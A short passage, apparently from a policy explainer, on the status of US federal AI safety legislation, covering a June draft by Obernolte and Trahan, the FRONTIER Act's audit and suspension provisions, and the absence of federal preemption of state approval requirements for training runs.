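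The June draft has not become law. Obernolte and Trahan published it to collect comments before formally introducing it. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which has its own audit requirements and would let the commerce secretary suspend development. Congress had passed no new AI safety law by early December, and bills still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse unless someone reintroduces them. For now, no federal statute specifically forbids a state from requiring approval before a training run.
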